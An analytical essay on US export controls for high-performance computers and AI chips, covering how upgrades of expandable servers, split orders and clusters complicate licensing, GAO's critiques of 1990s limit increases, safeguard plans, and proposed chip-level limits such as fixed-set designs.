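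This evidence is only a partial answer to Reinsch, because it comes from a period when the United States and its allies all rated computers as shipped. If the United States alone began to count empty slots, a Japanese manufacturer could sell the university a four-processor server with room for 64 while an American competitor waited for its license. The advantage would be greatest for expandable machines, which are the ones the rule is meant to catch. American officials would need Japan and Germany to adopt the same rule, but the Wassenaar Arrangement gives them no way to require it.

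Even with allied agreement, American computers could reach Tier 3 through Tier 1 countries, where buyers needed no license for a computer of any size. Foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American re-export rules on unlicensed American computers. Reinsch's staff had searched the Internet and found sites in the Netherlands, Canada, Austria and Israel offering substantial numbers of computers, many above 2,000 MTOPS. Licensing computers at their largest possible configuration would not stop someone from buying a fully configured machine secondhand.

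### What counts as the largest configuration

Some of the critics GAO consulted in 2000 doubted that everyone would apply the rule the same way. The university's server, for example, reaches 25,700 MTOPS with today's processors in its 64 slots, but could reach 51,400 if the manufacturer releases a version next year that is twice as fast and fits the same slots. An exporter who counts only processors already on sale and one who counts announced models would therefore give the server very different ratings. Allowing for every future chip would leave the rating with no clear upper bound, while counting only current chips would let an owner exceed the licensed figure by installing faster ones later.

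A workable rule would probably count the fastest processor that the manufacturer supports when the computer ships. This would account for empty slots but not for later chip replacements. It would also give manufacturers a reason to wait until after the sale to certify faster processors.

Buyers could have avoided the rule by assembling a computer from parts. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told the Senate that sellers could ship processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS directly to civilian users in many Tier 3 countries, including China and Russia. Parts for four- and eight-processor systems were also generally uncontrolled. Rating complete machines at their largest size would not have affected any of these shipments. This gap mattered less for a 64-processor server, which depended on special boards and internal connections that few companies made. The rule would therefore have worked better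 on large expandable machines than on small ones, which were the most common.

Clusters are a more general way around the controls, since users can link ordinary computers after delivery without anyone noticing. In 1998 this seemed a limited problem. Jeffrey Phillips, another GAO official at the Senate hearing, said that many people, including the Stanford authors, did not think clustering alone should determine the limits. Two years later GAO said that controlling individual machines was ineffective because countries of concern could link so many uncontrolled ones. If that is right, the largest configuration of a single cabinet is a better measure than its configuration at shipment, but it still leaves out the computing power users can get by linking machines.

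### Blocking the slots

GAO's other option deals with small buyers more directly. The manufacturer could disable 47 of the 64 slots in the university's server before shipping it. The remaining 17 would allow at most 6,900 MTOPS with the current processors, so the university would need no license and could still quadruple its computing power later. For a military customer, the manufacturer could leave only the original four slots working. In both cases, the rating at shipment and the largest possible rating would fall on the same side of the limit, and officials would not have to guess what the buyer intended.

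GAO's recommendation did not specify a method. A manufacturer might omit the connectors, install a shorter backplane, or set the server's built-in software to ignore extra boards. The software setting would be the cheapest method and the easiest to reverse.

An owner with good engineers might undo any of these changes, or move the boards into an unmodified cabinet from another country. Officials told GAO in 2000 that users with unsupervised access to electronic tags for tracking exported computers could tamper with them without the American government's knowledge. The same is true of a blocked slot, which may remain in the owner's building for ten years.

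A physical block on upgrades can be useful even if an owner could defeat it. Rebuilding a backplane that carries data between dozens of processors is difficult, and an owner who tried would probably lose the manufacturer's support. An inspector can also see a restored connector more easily than an extra board in a slot that was always there. These obstacles would deter a university or a bank, but a weapons laboratory with government money, the buyer that matters most, has much more reason to try.

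Faster processors are harder to control. If the university replaced the chips in its 17 working slots with ones twice as fast, the server would rate 1,000 + 800 × 16 = 13,800 MTOPS, almost double the civilian limit, even with every block still in place. To prevent that, the manufacturer would also have to restrict which processors the server accepts.

### Limits inside the chip

Companies that build large AI systems expand them by connecting more chips, often across many servers, so a manufacturer has no single cabinet whose slots it could block. A comparable limit would have to be built into the chips and determine which other chips each can work with.

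The United States tried a crude version in October 2022, when its first rule on advanced AI chips covered a fast chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling Chinese customers versions with slower links. Slower links made a large cluster less efficient but did not limit the number of chips in it. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the test with one that did not depend on link speed. In the same rule, it asked the public for technical ways to keep controlled chips from working together in large numbers to train powerful AI models. Chips with a reliable limit of this kind might have qualified for an exemption from the controls.

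Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, proposed a design called "fixed set" in early 2024. The manufacturer would assign each chip to a group before sale. Chips in the group could exchange data at full speed, but their connections to chips outside it would be too slow for training a large model. A company that bought a set of 64 chips and another 64 a year later could not combine them into an effective system of 128, because the chips that train a large model have to exchange results constantly. The largest possible configuration would therefore be the one shipped, which is what GAO's second option was meant to achieve.

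A company could still run trained AI models for many customers on separate small sets, since each set can answer requests by itself. The limit would also complicate repairs. When one of the 64 chips in a set fails, the owner needs a replacement that the other 63 will accept, so the manufacturer must have some way to add a new chip to the set. Anyone who learned to imitate that procedure could enlarge the set at will.

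In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) sketched a broader design. A protected security module on each data-center chip would check that the chip had up-to-date software and, where applicable, a valid operating license, and would stop the chip from working if it did not. The software could then enforce limits on how the owner used the chip. CNAS treated full tamper-proofing, which would reduce the need for physical inspections, as a goal for later generations. Owners could therefore tamper with the early versions, much as they could with a blocked slot, although breaking into a chip takes rarer skills than soldering a connector.

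Later proposals aim to give manufacturers a reason to develop such features. CNAS (2024) recommended public research funding and a promise to exempt hardware with an approved set of security features from new export restrictions. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposed a similar incentive under the AI chip rule of January 2025. Buyers in a group of less trusted countries would get a smaller license-free allowance for ordinary chips, and could reach the original limit of 1,700 only with chips that the government had certified as highly secure. In May 2025 the government announced that it would rescind the rule, including the allowance that this proposal would have modified.

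The technology was still at the research stage that spring. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argued that built-in mechanisms could help developers prove how they had trained a model, and called for more work on building them reliably. The regulations have not created a market for these mechanisms either. In 2026, entry 4A090 still covered a computer or board with a single listed chip, no matter how few other chips it could connect to. A manufacturer that adopted the fixed set would have a less flexible product and still have to apply for the same licenses.

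## The case for setting limits above what users can upgrade freely

A government that cannot tell whether owners have filled the empty slots in their servers can raise the limit above the performance of a full server. Filling the slots then no longer takes a server over the limit, and licensing officers can spend their time on the few machines so large that only the manufacturer's engineers can install and expand them.

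Goodman and colleagues worked out the reasoning for such a limit in 1995. As a precedent, the Commerce Department had made the IBM PC-XT and similar machines freely exportable in January 1985, because manufacturers around the world were selling too many to track. Goodman and colleagues concluded that much more powerful servers, built from the same parts as office workstations, had also become too numerous to track.

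### How to find a workable limit

The study rests on three premises: important security problems need powerful computers, countries of concern can work on those problems, and governments can control the machines. Its 1998 follow-up re-examined all three.

A control has a purpose only if there are hard problems and adversaries able to work on them, and it can work only if the machines are controllable. Goodman and colleagues judged that all three premises still held in 1995, though less firmly than during the Cold War.

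The paper then uses these premises to set two bounds on the control limit. The lower bound is the rating of the most powerful computer that governments cannot control or that countries of concern can build themselves, whichever is higher. The upper bound is the lowest rating needed for important military work that uncontrollable machines cannot do. Any limit between the two is defensible. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, no limit is defensible, because adversaries can already get every computer worth denying them.

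To estimate the upper bound, the researchers asked people in American defense programs for the least powerful computer that would still do their job, then looked up its rating. The answers were somewhat subjective, and the scientists were used to asking for faster machines, not the slowest acceptable one. The study used data on about 700 Defense Department applications, but it lasted only about three months, so the researchers had time for interviews on only a small fraction of them. Many research applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, and the researchers considered it too late to restrict these through export controls. One group of more demanding uses, including acoustic sensors and radar imaging, started at around 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting and image processing aboard unmanned aircraft, started at 10,000 MTOPS.

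### What makes a computer uncontrollable

The authors called machines "uncontrollable" if officials and manufacturers could not keep track of them with a tolerable amount of time, effort and money, even if a government might still be able to stop a sale. They accepted that this was a matter of degree and that people would disagree about what was tolerable. They used six factors to discuss individual machines.

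| Factor | Why it matters | Detail from the 1995 study |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Owners can easily move a small machine | Rack and desktop systems need no special room |
| Age | Owners resell old machines, and manufacturers lose track of them | Half of one manufacturer's systems left their original sites within four years |
| Scalability | Owners can raise a small machine above the limit | Most shared-memory servers accept more processors without new software |
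| Number in use | Nobody can check tens of thousands of locations | Companies thought tracking became difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand units |
| Dealers | No single company follows a machine from factory to user | Digital Equipment Corporation sold directly only to large corporate accounts |
| Entry price | A cheap starting model attracts more buyers | Below about $500,000, many university departments could buy one |

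(GAO's later summary of the six factors has computing power in place of age.)

The study distinguishes two dimensions of scalability: range, which is the difference in size between the smallest version of a system and the largest it can grow into, and how easily the owner can add parts. Ease matters more for export control. The Cray CS6400 could not be expanded as far as the massively parallel machines, but its owner could add processors while it was running, without the manufacturer's engineers, who would have noticed what the customer was building.

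The Silicon Graphics Challenge could hold up to 36 processors, and several thousand of its chassis, many sold by dealers, were in use by mid-1995. Silicon Graphics and Cray were confident that they still knew where nearly every chassis was, but they could not know how many processors each one held. Filling a chassis could cost a lot: a related model, the PowerChallenge, sold in March 1994 for $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18.

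Goodman and colleagues treated these two product lines as the most powerful uncontrollable computers of the day, which put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They could forecast this because they assumed a new model became uncontrollable about two years after it first shipped, once many were in use and a secondhand market had formed. The machines that would set the bound in 1997 were therefore already coming onto the market. Clusters barely affected the estimate because they did poorly on many kinds of work.

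This left several possible limits. At 4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS, the government would control everything it could, but the figure would be out of date within a year or so. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 would last through 1996 and free very little additional military work from control. A limit above 7,000 would end control over the sensor and radar applications, and one above 10,000 would also end control over weather forecasting and some simulation of nuclear explosions. The government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in Tier 3, the highest figure that kept both groups of military uses above the limit.

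### The limits after 1996

Goodman and colleagues recommended a review at least once a year. The Tier 3 limit did not change until 1999, but then it changed five times in less than three years.

| Date announced or in force | Tier 3 limit for civilian users | Multiple of the 1996 limit |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 1 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 2.9 |
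| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 12 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 27 |
| Until March 2023 | 29 WT | roughly 8,000 |
| Since March 2023 | 70 WT | roughly 19,000 |

Military users in Tier 3 had a lower limit until August 2000, when the government merged the two limits. The multiples for the WT limits are approximate, because MTOPS and WT count different kinds of arithmetic. They are based on *License Exceptions TSR and APP Levels*, a comparison of the two units on the Commerce Department's export control website, which pairs 190,000 MTOPS with 0.1 WT. Between the change of unit in 2006 and the increase of 2023, the government raised the limit several more times, including in 2012 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, Federal Register, 2012) and 2016 (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, Federal Register,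 2016).

Officials usually based the new limit on a popular server. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson trace the 2002 limit to Intel's Itanium chip. One Itanium was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, and a common server with 32 of them was rated at 190,000, exactly the new limit. Servers of the same size prompted the 2023 increase. According to the Federal Register, 32-socket servers had come close to 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the newest processors, and banks, hospitals and genetic researchers wanted more of these servers for their databases.

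The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement thought that a limit of 70 WT would leave room for a few years' growth. If a full 32-socket server rated about 29 WT in 2022, its processors could become about 2.4 times as fast before it needed a license. Until then, a server shipped half empty would stay under the limit even if its user later filled it, so the controls don't need to account for upgrades to this class of machine.

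These decisions went further than the study in one respect. Goodman and colleagues called a model uncontrollable only after it had been on sale for about two years. GAO found that the increases in 2000 relied on industry forecasts about processors due within six months, so the government was declaring machines uncontrollable before anyone had bought or resold them.

President Clinton went further in January 2001 and supported ending controls on high-performance computers, saying there was no meaningful measure to base them on. He kept the controls because the defense act for fiscal year 1998 required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements.

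### Fewer licenses, more exports

The 1996 limits reduced paperwork, as their supporters had hoped. Between fiscal years 1995 and 1997, license applications fell from 459 to 125 and approvals from 395 to 42. Over the same period, according to GAO, exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330, and exports to Tier 3 rose from 25 to 171. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not account for the whole change. The counts also cover slightly different ranges, since the earlier one starts at 1,500 MTOPS and most of the later one at 2,000.

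The low number of denials can support either side. Commerce denied only one application in fiscal year 1995, so hundreds of exporters had waited for permission they were almost certain to get. But exporters or officials withdrew another 63 applications, some of which might have been denied. Licensing also let officials attach conditions to the sales they approved.

Licensing delays hurt exporters because a powerful workstation stayed current for only 18 months to two years. The Commerce Department's review of the controls in force during 1998, *High Performance Computers*, reports that approvals for Tier 3 routinely took more than ninety days, so an exporter could lose an eighth or more of the time a machine was current waiting for an answer. By then the new advance-notice procedure had brought some sales back into the licensing system. Commerce approved 75 licenses in fiscal year 1998, including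 eight for Tier 3 sales that another department had first objected to.

### GAO's objections and the Commerce Department's reply

In September 1998 GAO concluded that the government had relied on weak evidence when it relaxed the controls. GAO found no data or analysis in the Stanford study to show that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study asserted that the cost of preventing leaks was no longer tolerable but did not calculate it, and it gave only vague thresholds for its six factors. GAO said a proper assessment would have included data on the machines, the estimated cost of enforcement, and a comparison with other rules that might have kept the machines under control for longer.

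GAO also objected that nobody had assessed the threat. The study was supposed to examine how countries of concern could use these computers, but it discussed only American uses. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not collect enough information to do more. The Defense Department had not assessed the threat either, and a former official said this was because nobody had asked it to.

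Commerce replied that it had based the decision on the rapid pace of technical change, the wide availability of computers, the difficulty of controlling them and their limited importance to military programs. It argued that a country could do much of its military work on ordinary machines and that having a powerful computer would not by itself improve a country's weapons industry. GAO asked for the research behind this claim and received only the Stanford study. The Defense Department said that the study was only one of many sources and that the department had considered the risks, but it gave GAO no new documents to show how.

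Much of the dispute between GAO and Commerce was about the meaning of "available." GAO used the definition in export law, under which a computer is available abroad if foreign suppliers sell comparable machines without restriction and in sufficient quantity. By that test, Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Commerce called the test a relic of the Cold War and preferred to count a computer as available if a buyer could find it anywhere in the world, whoever had made it.

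Commerce's question is closer to what a weapons laboratory would ask, since a secondhand American server calculates as well as a Japanese one. But it makes the argument partly circular. *High Performance Computers* acknowledges that American companies dominated the market above 5,000 MTOPS, so machines in that range spread largely because the United States allowed their export. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told GAO that American exports of computers and parts helped create the foreign availability that others cited as a reason for decontrol.

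Commerce had better evidence at lower ratings. In 1998 nearly all of the 33 Wassenaar members wanted to stop controlling computers below 4,000 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers* names the United States and Britain as the only opponents in one passage, and the United States alone in another. Either way, the United States could not have kept a low limit for long with so little support.

GAO's complaint about the missing threat assessment applies most obviously to the upper bound. A June 1998 Department of Energy study found that powerful computers could help China's nuclear program more than any other country's, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines rated from 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS because they had gathered data from their tests that May. Those ratings are below the level that Goodman and colleagues considered controllable,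 so it may be impossible to keep some useful computers from a weapons program.

However, the lower bound also depends on the threat. Goodman and colleagues wrote that the tolerable cost of control depends partly on the harm a diverted machine could do. Tracking several thousand servers is a waste of money if an extra 2,000 MTOPS would make little difference to a weapons program, but a government might gladly pay for it if the extra performance would replace a nuclear test. Without an estimate of the harm, the claim that control had become too expensive was unproven, although it may well have been right.

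Later increases had the same weakness. The law required the President to report to Congress on all military uses of computers up to each new limit. The August 2000 report covered 22 such uses, but a 1998 government study had identified 172. Of those, 47 ran on machines between the old limit of 20,000 MTOPS and the new one of 28,000. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report for the new WT limit did not fully meet the law's requirements either. Officials had kept using the lower bound to set limits but had largely neglected the upper one.

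### Is control impossible, or is the machine the wrong thing to measure?

Size, age, numbers, dealers and price all affect whether officials can find a computer, while scalability affects whether they know how powerful it has become after upgrades. A government that has lost track of a machine will struggle to control it under any hardware rule. If it knows where the machine is but not how many processors are inside, it may only need a way to track processors.

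In 1995 Silicon Graphics and Cray could still locate nearly all of their chassis. Because these machines were easy to upgrade, their rating at shipment was a poor guide to the finished computer, but that did not mean they were impossible to control. Officials could have monitored the processor boards, which came from few suppliers and fitted few machines. GAO made a similar point when it said that licensing computers at their largest configuration would make them controllable again.

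Monitoring the boards would have worked less well as the machines aged. Someone with two half-full Challenge servers could move 18 processors from one to the other and have a full 36-processor machine without ordering any parts. With thousands of chassis in use and dealers reselling them, a buyer could also collect boards secondhand. The other five factors would then have undermined a control on boards as they did the control on whole computers, but a few years later.

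The study's two-year delay is also poorly suited to upgrades. It makes sense for resale because a secondhand market takes time to form, but a new server is as easy to expand on the day it arrives as it is two years later. If a model introduced in 1996 could grow from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could order the smaller version without a license and fill the slots the next month. To prevent this, the limit has to exceed the maximum performance of every new model that owners can expand themselves, as it did for 32-socket servers in 2023.

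In December 2000, GAO found that controls on individual machines were ineffective, which was close to what supporters of higher limits had been saying for years. By then people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, two and a half times the limit for a single computer. But GAO did not recommend a higher limit. It considered MTOPS a poor basis for any limit on single machines.

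A limit on whole machines still works for the largest systems. In 1995 these cost more than $10 million each, at most tens of units existed, and their owners depended on the manufacturer to install and run them. *High Performance Computers* describes very large machines as still controllable in 1998. If officials have only enough staff to follow a few hundred computers, they should follow these.

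A limit set below the level users can upgrade to freely still has some value, even if determined buyers can evade it. Goodman and colleagues noted that a threshold of 4,200 to 5,000 MTOPS might be useful for triggering a closer review of individual sales. Raising the limit gave up much of the information about such sales, because Congress had tied other requirements to similar thresholds. From February 2001, exporters had to give advance notice of a sale to a Tier 3 country only if the computer exceeded 28,000 MTOPS, and the threshold for required checks after delivery rose to the same level. Officials who later wanted to review parts going into a smaller server might not have known about the server.

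## The case for reviewing each addition against the finished system

American licensing officers chose a middle course between treating empty slots as already filled and letting owners fill them freely. They disregard computing power that a buyer might add later. If the buyer does order more, and the order needs a license, they judge the whole computer as it will be after installation. BIS's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, which was on the agency's website in 2004, states that officials evaluate a transaction "based on the final configuration of the system."

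The university with four processors in a server that holds 64 could expand to 17 without a license. The supplier would have to apply for one only when adding the eighteenth, which would take the server to 7,300 MTOPS, past the civilian limit. Officials would then review the 7,300-MTOPS computer the university wanted, rather than the 25,700-MTOPS computer it would have if it filled the server.

Officials who wait for the upgrade order do not have to guess at the first sale whether the buyer will ever fill the slots. They learn how many processors the owner wants and can ask how the server has been used. Buyers who do not expand their servers never have to apply, so American manufacturers do not lose those sales to foreign competitors.

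### How 69,000 and 140,000 become 209,000

In an example from BIS's guidance, a user already has a system rated at 69,000 MTOPS, received under either a license or the license exception for computers, and wants to add 140,000 MTOPS. The exporter must enter the total, 209,000 MTOPS, on the application, although the shipment accounts for only two-thirds of it.

The Tier 3 limit in 2004 was 190,000 MTOPS. The old system and the addition were each below that limit, but their total was above it. An officer who rated only the addition would have found nothing that needed a license.

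BIS cautions in the same guidance that the rating of a combined system is not always the sum of its parts' ratings, and refers exporters to the full formula. In GAO's 1999 figures for Xeon servers, two separate four-processor servers had ratings that totaled 9,168 MTOPS, but a single server with all eight processors was rated at 8,983. An exporter who added the two ratings would have overstated the result by 185 MTOPS, an error of only 2 percent that could still put a computer on the wrong side of a limit.

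Removing old hardware can matter more. Suppose the user in BIS's example has to make room for the new boards by removing old ones that contribute 20,000 MTOPS. The finished system then rates about 189,000 MTOPS, just under the limit, and the addition may not need a license.

The current measure, APP, is simpler in this respect because it gives every processor of the same type the same weight. The sum is still wrong if the owner removes old boards.

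### What officials ask about the computer and its users

To check the total, officials need facts about a machine they may never have reviewed. BIS told exporters to describe the "old" system, including its type, its rating, and the number and speed of its processors. If one application covered several systems, each needed its own form.

A license for a Tier 3 country usually required a security safeguard plan, which the end user signed to accept conditions on the computer. These plans were particularly useful for upgrades, because a computer that first shipped under the limit had none. When the owner ordered an addition that needed a license, officials could ask for a plan covering the whole machine.

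According to BIS, about 90 percent of licenses for Tier 3 countries came with a standard plan, which the exporter could help write and deliver. Military users, universities, and buyers of especially powerful computers would most likely need a plan certified by their own government. The exporter could find the right ministry and brief its staff, but could not handle the document. The user signed the plan and took it to the ministry, which certified it and gave it to the American embassy to forward to the licensing officer. BIS presumably wanted a foreign government to back the user's promise, and did not want the document handled by a company with a sale at stake.

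Every high-performance computer exported to China under license also needed an end-user certificate from the Chinese trade ministry. The ministry issued certificates only to Chinese legal entities, so an exporter with any other kind of customer in China submitted an American form instead.

A computer's owner may not be its only user. Exporters had to state whether people at other sites would use the computer over a network, where those people were, and how much of the machine they could use. If they had full access and could run any program, BIS might require an addition to the safeguard plan for each site, usually signed by someone responsible there. A corporation whose branches could run only its financial software needed a single plan. An upgrade can change who uses the computer and how much of it they can use, even if the owner stays the same, because the owner can share or rent out spare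 capacity.

Officials had few other ways to control remote use. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Officials with doubts about a remote user could act on them most easily when the computer, or an addition to it, needed a license for another reason. The November 2026 rule narrowed this gap for advanced chips in large data centers, but not for conventional servers.

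After shipping an upgrade or a licensed computer above 190,000 MTOPS, the exporter also had to send BIS a report by the end of the following month. Inspectors could then find the hardware if they wanted to visit it.

### Advance notice, 1998 to 2001

For three years officials also heard about many additions that did not need a license. In 1997, GAO reported, several high-performance computers had reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without licenses. Congress responded in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law that November.

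The act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*, created the advance-notice procedure for computers above 2,000 MTOPS going to Tier 3 countries. The heads of four departments (State, Defense, Commerce and Energy) each had ten days to object in writing, as did the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. If any of them objected, the exporter needed a license.

These provisions mention computers but not parts. A buyer might therefore have avoided notice by ordering a small server first and the rest of the processors a month later. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), the rule that carried out the act, dealt with this by also requiring exporters to give notice before sending items that they knew would take a previously exported computer beyond 2,000 MTOPS. The university's server would have passed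 that threshold with its fifth processor, at 2,100 MTOPS, long before the eighteenth made a license necessary.

The procedure was quick by licensing standards. The exporter filled in the ordinary application form and marked it "Other", but could leave out the supporting documents. The Bureau of Export Administration estimated that this took 52.5 minutes. The bureau had 24 hours after registering a complete form to refer it to the other agencies, which had nine days to reply. The exporter could ship on the eleventh day.

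Officials could not pause the notice period while they checked a buyer or waited for more information, as they can in a normal license review. An agency that still had questions on the ninth day had good reason to object, since an objection turned the notice into a license application and gave the agency more time.

An exporter that knew an addition would take the computer past the 7,000-MTOPS civilian limit had to apply for a license from the start, rather than just give notice. The agencies' silence also did not protect an exporter that knew the buyer was working on weapons.

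According to GAO, exporters gave notice of 938 proposed sales to apparently civilian users between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies let 828 proceed without a license and required applications for 101, or about 11 percent, mostly because they suspected military or weapons work. Most of these applications involved China, India and Israel.

GAO also found nine cases in which officials required a license for a user of concern who had earlier received high-performance computers without one. These cases are some of the best evidence for reviewing later orders as well as first ones, because the earlier sales went through when only exporters judged the customer, and the later sales did not go through once officials reviewed the customer too. GAO's count does not separate additions to existing machines from purchases of new ones, so it supports reviewing repeat customers more directly than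 it supports the final-configuration rule.

Exporters stopped giving notice on March 20, 2001, although the act had not expired. The act allows the President to raise the notice level, but a new level takes effect only sixty days after a report to Congress, so the notice level tended to lag behind the license limit. Once it reached the limit of 85,000 MTOPS set that January, every computer above it needed a license anyway and notice had no further purpose, which is probably why the requirement ended. The reports to Congress continued for years. BIS records one on June 1, 2016, for that year's increase in the limit.

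When the notice requirement ended, officials lost an early warning of upgrades. In 1998 an exporter who knew about the university's server had to tell officials about the fifth processor. By 2004 a civilian owner in a Tier 3 country could expand a system to 190,000 MTOPS without anyone notifying them.

### The rules that remain

Much of the licensing procedure is still in force. BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* requires a signed safeguard plan with license applications for high-performance computers. In the August 2026 text, this requirement also covers "components or electronic assemblies to upgrade existing 'computer' installations" in Tier 3 countries and four others. BIS's website had the same wording in February 2025.

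That wording is broad because it doesn't depend on whether the existing installation is a high-performance computer or will become one. Read literally, it requires a plan from a company in China that wants a licensed board to upgrade its server from 15 WT to 30 WT. A narrower reading is possible because the paragraph opens with the purpose of the safeguards, which is to keep high-performance computers in peaceful use.

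The supplement is stricter than the 2004 guidance about timing. Exporters could once obtain the plan while officials were reviewing the application, but now they must submit it with the application. For upgrades in Country Group D:1, which includes China, the exporter must also send technical specifications and product brochures to support the figures on the form.

The supplement's paragraph on computers requires an APP but does not repeat the sentence about the final configuration, so it does not specify that an upgrade's APP means the APP of the finished computer. Officials probably still want that figure, since they can learn little from a board's APP about what its owner will be able to calculate. But the clearest statement of the rule is in guidance that is more than twenty years old and uses a discontinued measure.

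The rule of November 2026 probably did not change the safeguard-plan requirement. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists part 748 among the ten parts of the regulations that the rule amends, but it mentions no change to these plans in its summary. The changes it describes there concern remote access, advanced chips, chip manufacturing and the repeal of the January 2025 rule on AI chips, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The repeal may be why part 748 is on the list, because the supplement had instructions for countries with an allocation of total chip performance, a feature of the repealed rule. An exporter preparing an upgrade application should still check the amended text.

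Section 743.2 of the regulations, listed in the eCFR as *High Performance Computers*, also still requires reports after shipment. In July 2026 it covered computers going to Tier 3 countries and "commodities used to enhance computers previously exported or reexported" there. The exporter must give the license number, the user's name and address, the shipping details, and the model numbers, serial numbers and APP of the goods. Part 743 was also amended in November, perhaps because exporters must now report certain chip shipments to American-owned companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

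The reports go by courier to the HPC Team, which the Bureau of Export Administration (1998) created to handle the inspections required by the 1998 act. The reports are due by the end of the month after the shipment. The original deadline was thirty days from export, but the bureau relaxed it in November 1998.

Section 743.2 applies only where the APP is above the limit for whole computers, now 70 WT, but it is unclear whether this means the APP of the upgrade or of the finished computer. An exporter would have to report a 15-WT board that raises a 60-WT server to 75 WT only if the finished computer's APP counts. The 1998 rule was clearer, because it applied to items that the exporter knew would take a previously exported computer past the threshold. Rating the finished computer fits that history better. If only the upgrade were rated, exporters would hardly ever have to report one.

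Applications for advanced AI chips follow a different method. The exporter adds up the TPP of all the chips in the shipment, but the supplement does not require counting chips the customer already has. If a data center with 1,000 accelerators orders 64 more, the exporter therefore has to count only the 64. Each batch still gets its own review, because the exporter must submit a purchase order and BIS generally limits the license to the quantity on it, so the owner cannot use leftover permission for a later expansion.

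Officials now want to know more about the users of some AI chips than they did in 2004. Under BIS's May 2026 text of part 748, an exporter to China can get case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for chips below a set performance level. To qualify, it must, among other things, list intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, obtain the data center's procedures for screening its customers, and describe the site's physical security.

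### Three orders below the limit

Officials work out a final configuration only when someone applies for a license. If no part of an addition needs a license, nobody applies, and an owner who expands in small steps may end up with a large system that no official has reviewed.

Suppose that in 2004 a civilian company in a Tier 3 country has the 69,000-MTOPS system from BIS's example. Over eighteen months it orders three sets of processor boards from three dealers, and each set adds 45,000 MTOPS. For simplicity, assume the ratings add exactly.

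| Order | Rating after installation | If the dealer knows about the whole system | If the dealer knows only its own order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 114,000 MTOPS | No license needed | Ships without a license |
| Second | 159,000 MTOPS | No license needed | Ships without a license |
| Third | 204,000 MTOPS | License needed, with review at 204,000 | Ships without a license |

The company ends up with nearly the same computer as the user in BIS's example. The first two orders are within the rules no matter which dealer fills them, because the system stays below 190,000 MTOPS. The third order breaks the rules because it takes the system over that limit, but a dealer who doesn't know about the first two sees only a shipment rated at less than a quarter of the limit.

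Defenders of the policy can reply that the rules on end use, and the license exception's condition on known upgrades, apply to every order, however small. An exporter cannot escape these rules by refusing to ask, because the regulations treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. A dealer selling boards for a large server also normally has to ask which model the customer owns, and perhaps which boards are already in it, to make sure the new ones will work.

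This is a good answer for a manufacturer that services the machine, but a much weaker one for a dealer who receives an order for common parts from a respectable-looking company. The company can tell each dealer as little as possible, and the condition on upgrades does not stop a shipment if the dealer honestly does not know about the earlier orders. A yearly total for each customer, like the one that applies to small orders of linking equipment, would catch three orders placed with one dealer but not orders split among three. Once the parts have shipped, someone has to visit the machine to discover the upgrade. Commerce had completed checks on only about 27 percent of the computers exported in fiscal year 1998 when GAO reported the next year.

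A later application can reveal earlier upgrades. If the company orders a fourth set of boards and this dealer applies for a license, the dealer has to report the whole computer's performance, 249,000 MTOPS. Officials would then learn about the first three sets, provided that the company described its computer honestly. They could investigate the third dealer and make a safeguard plan a condition of the fourth sale. But refusing the license would block only the fourth set, and the company would still have its 204,000-MTOPS computer.

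If the company were in China, the same three orders would be handled differently under current rules, because even a single board for a large server now normally needs a license. The first dealer would have to apply for one, so officials would learn of the server before the company expanded it. Splitting the purchase would still help the company avoid review if it were buying loose processors or small complete servers, which are outside entry 4A003.

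End-use rules cover some of these items. A list attached to the rules, in the August 2026 text on CustomsMobile, includes computers above 0.5 WT that are not powerful enough for entry 4A003. A 15-WT server may need a license if the exporter knows that it is going to a user those rules cover. But the list item covers only computers, so it does not include a processor that the same user orders separately for a server already installed.

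## The case for controlling chips instead of computers

Since October 2022, the United States has controlled exports of the most powerful processors based on the chips' own performance, whatever machine they go into. An advanced AI chip needs a license to be shipped to China whether it is in a new server, on a board for an old one, or by itself. The exporter can calculate the chip's rating from its specifications and does not need to know what the customer already owns.

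The older APP limit on whole computers remains in force, and a server can exceed both that limit and the one for chips. After one company complained that the two limits seemed to conflict, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a paragraph to entry 4A003 in October 2023 for computers that also contain a listed chip.

### How exporters rate a chip

Entry 3A090 covers the chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain them. Both entries use total processing performance:

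TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

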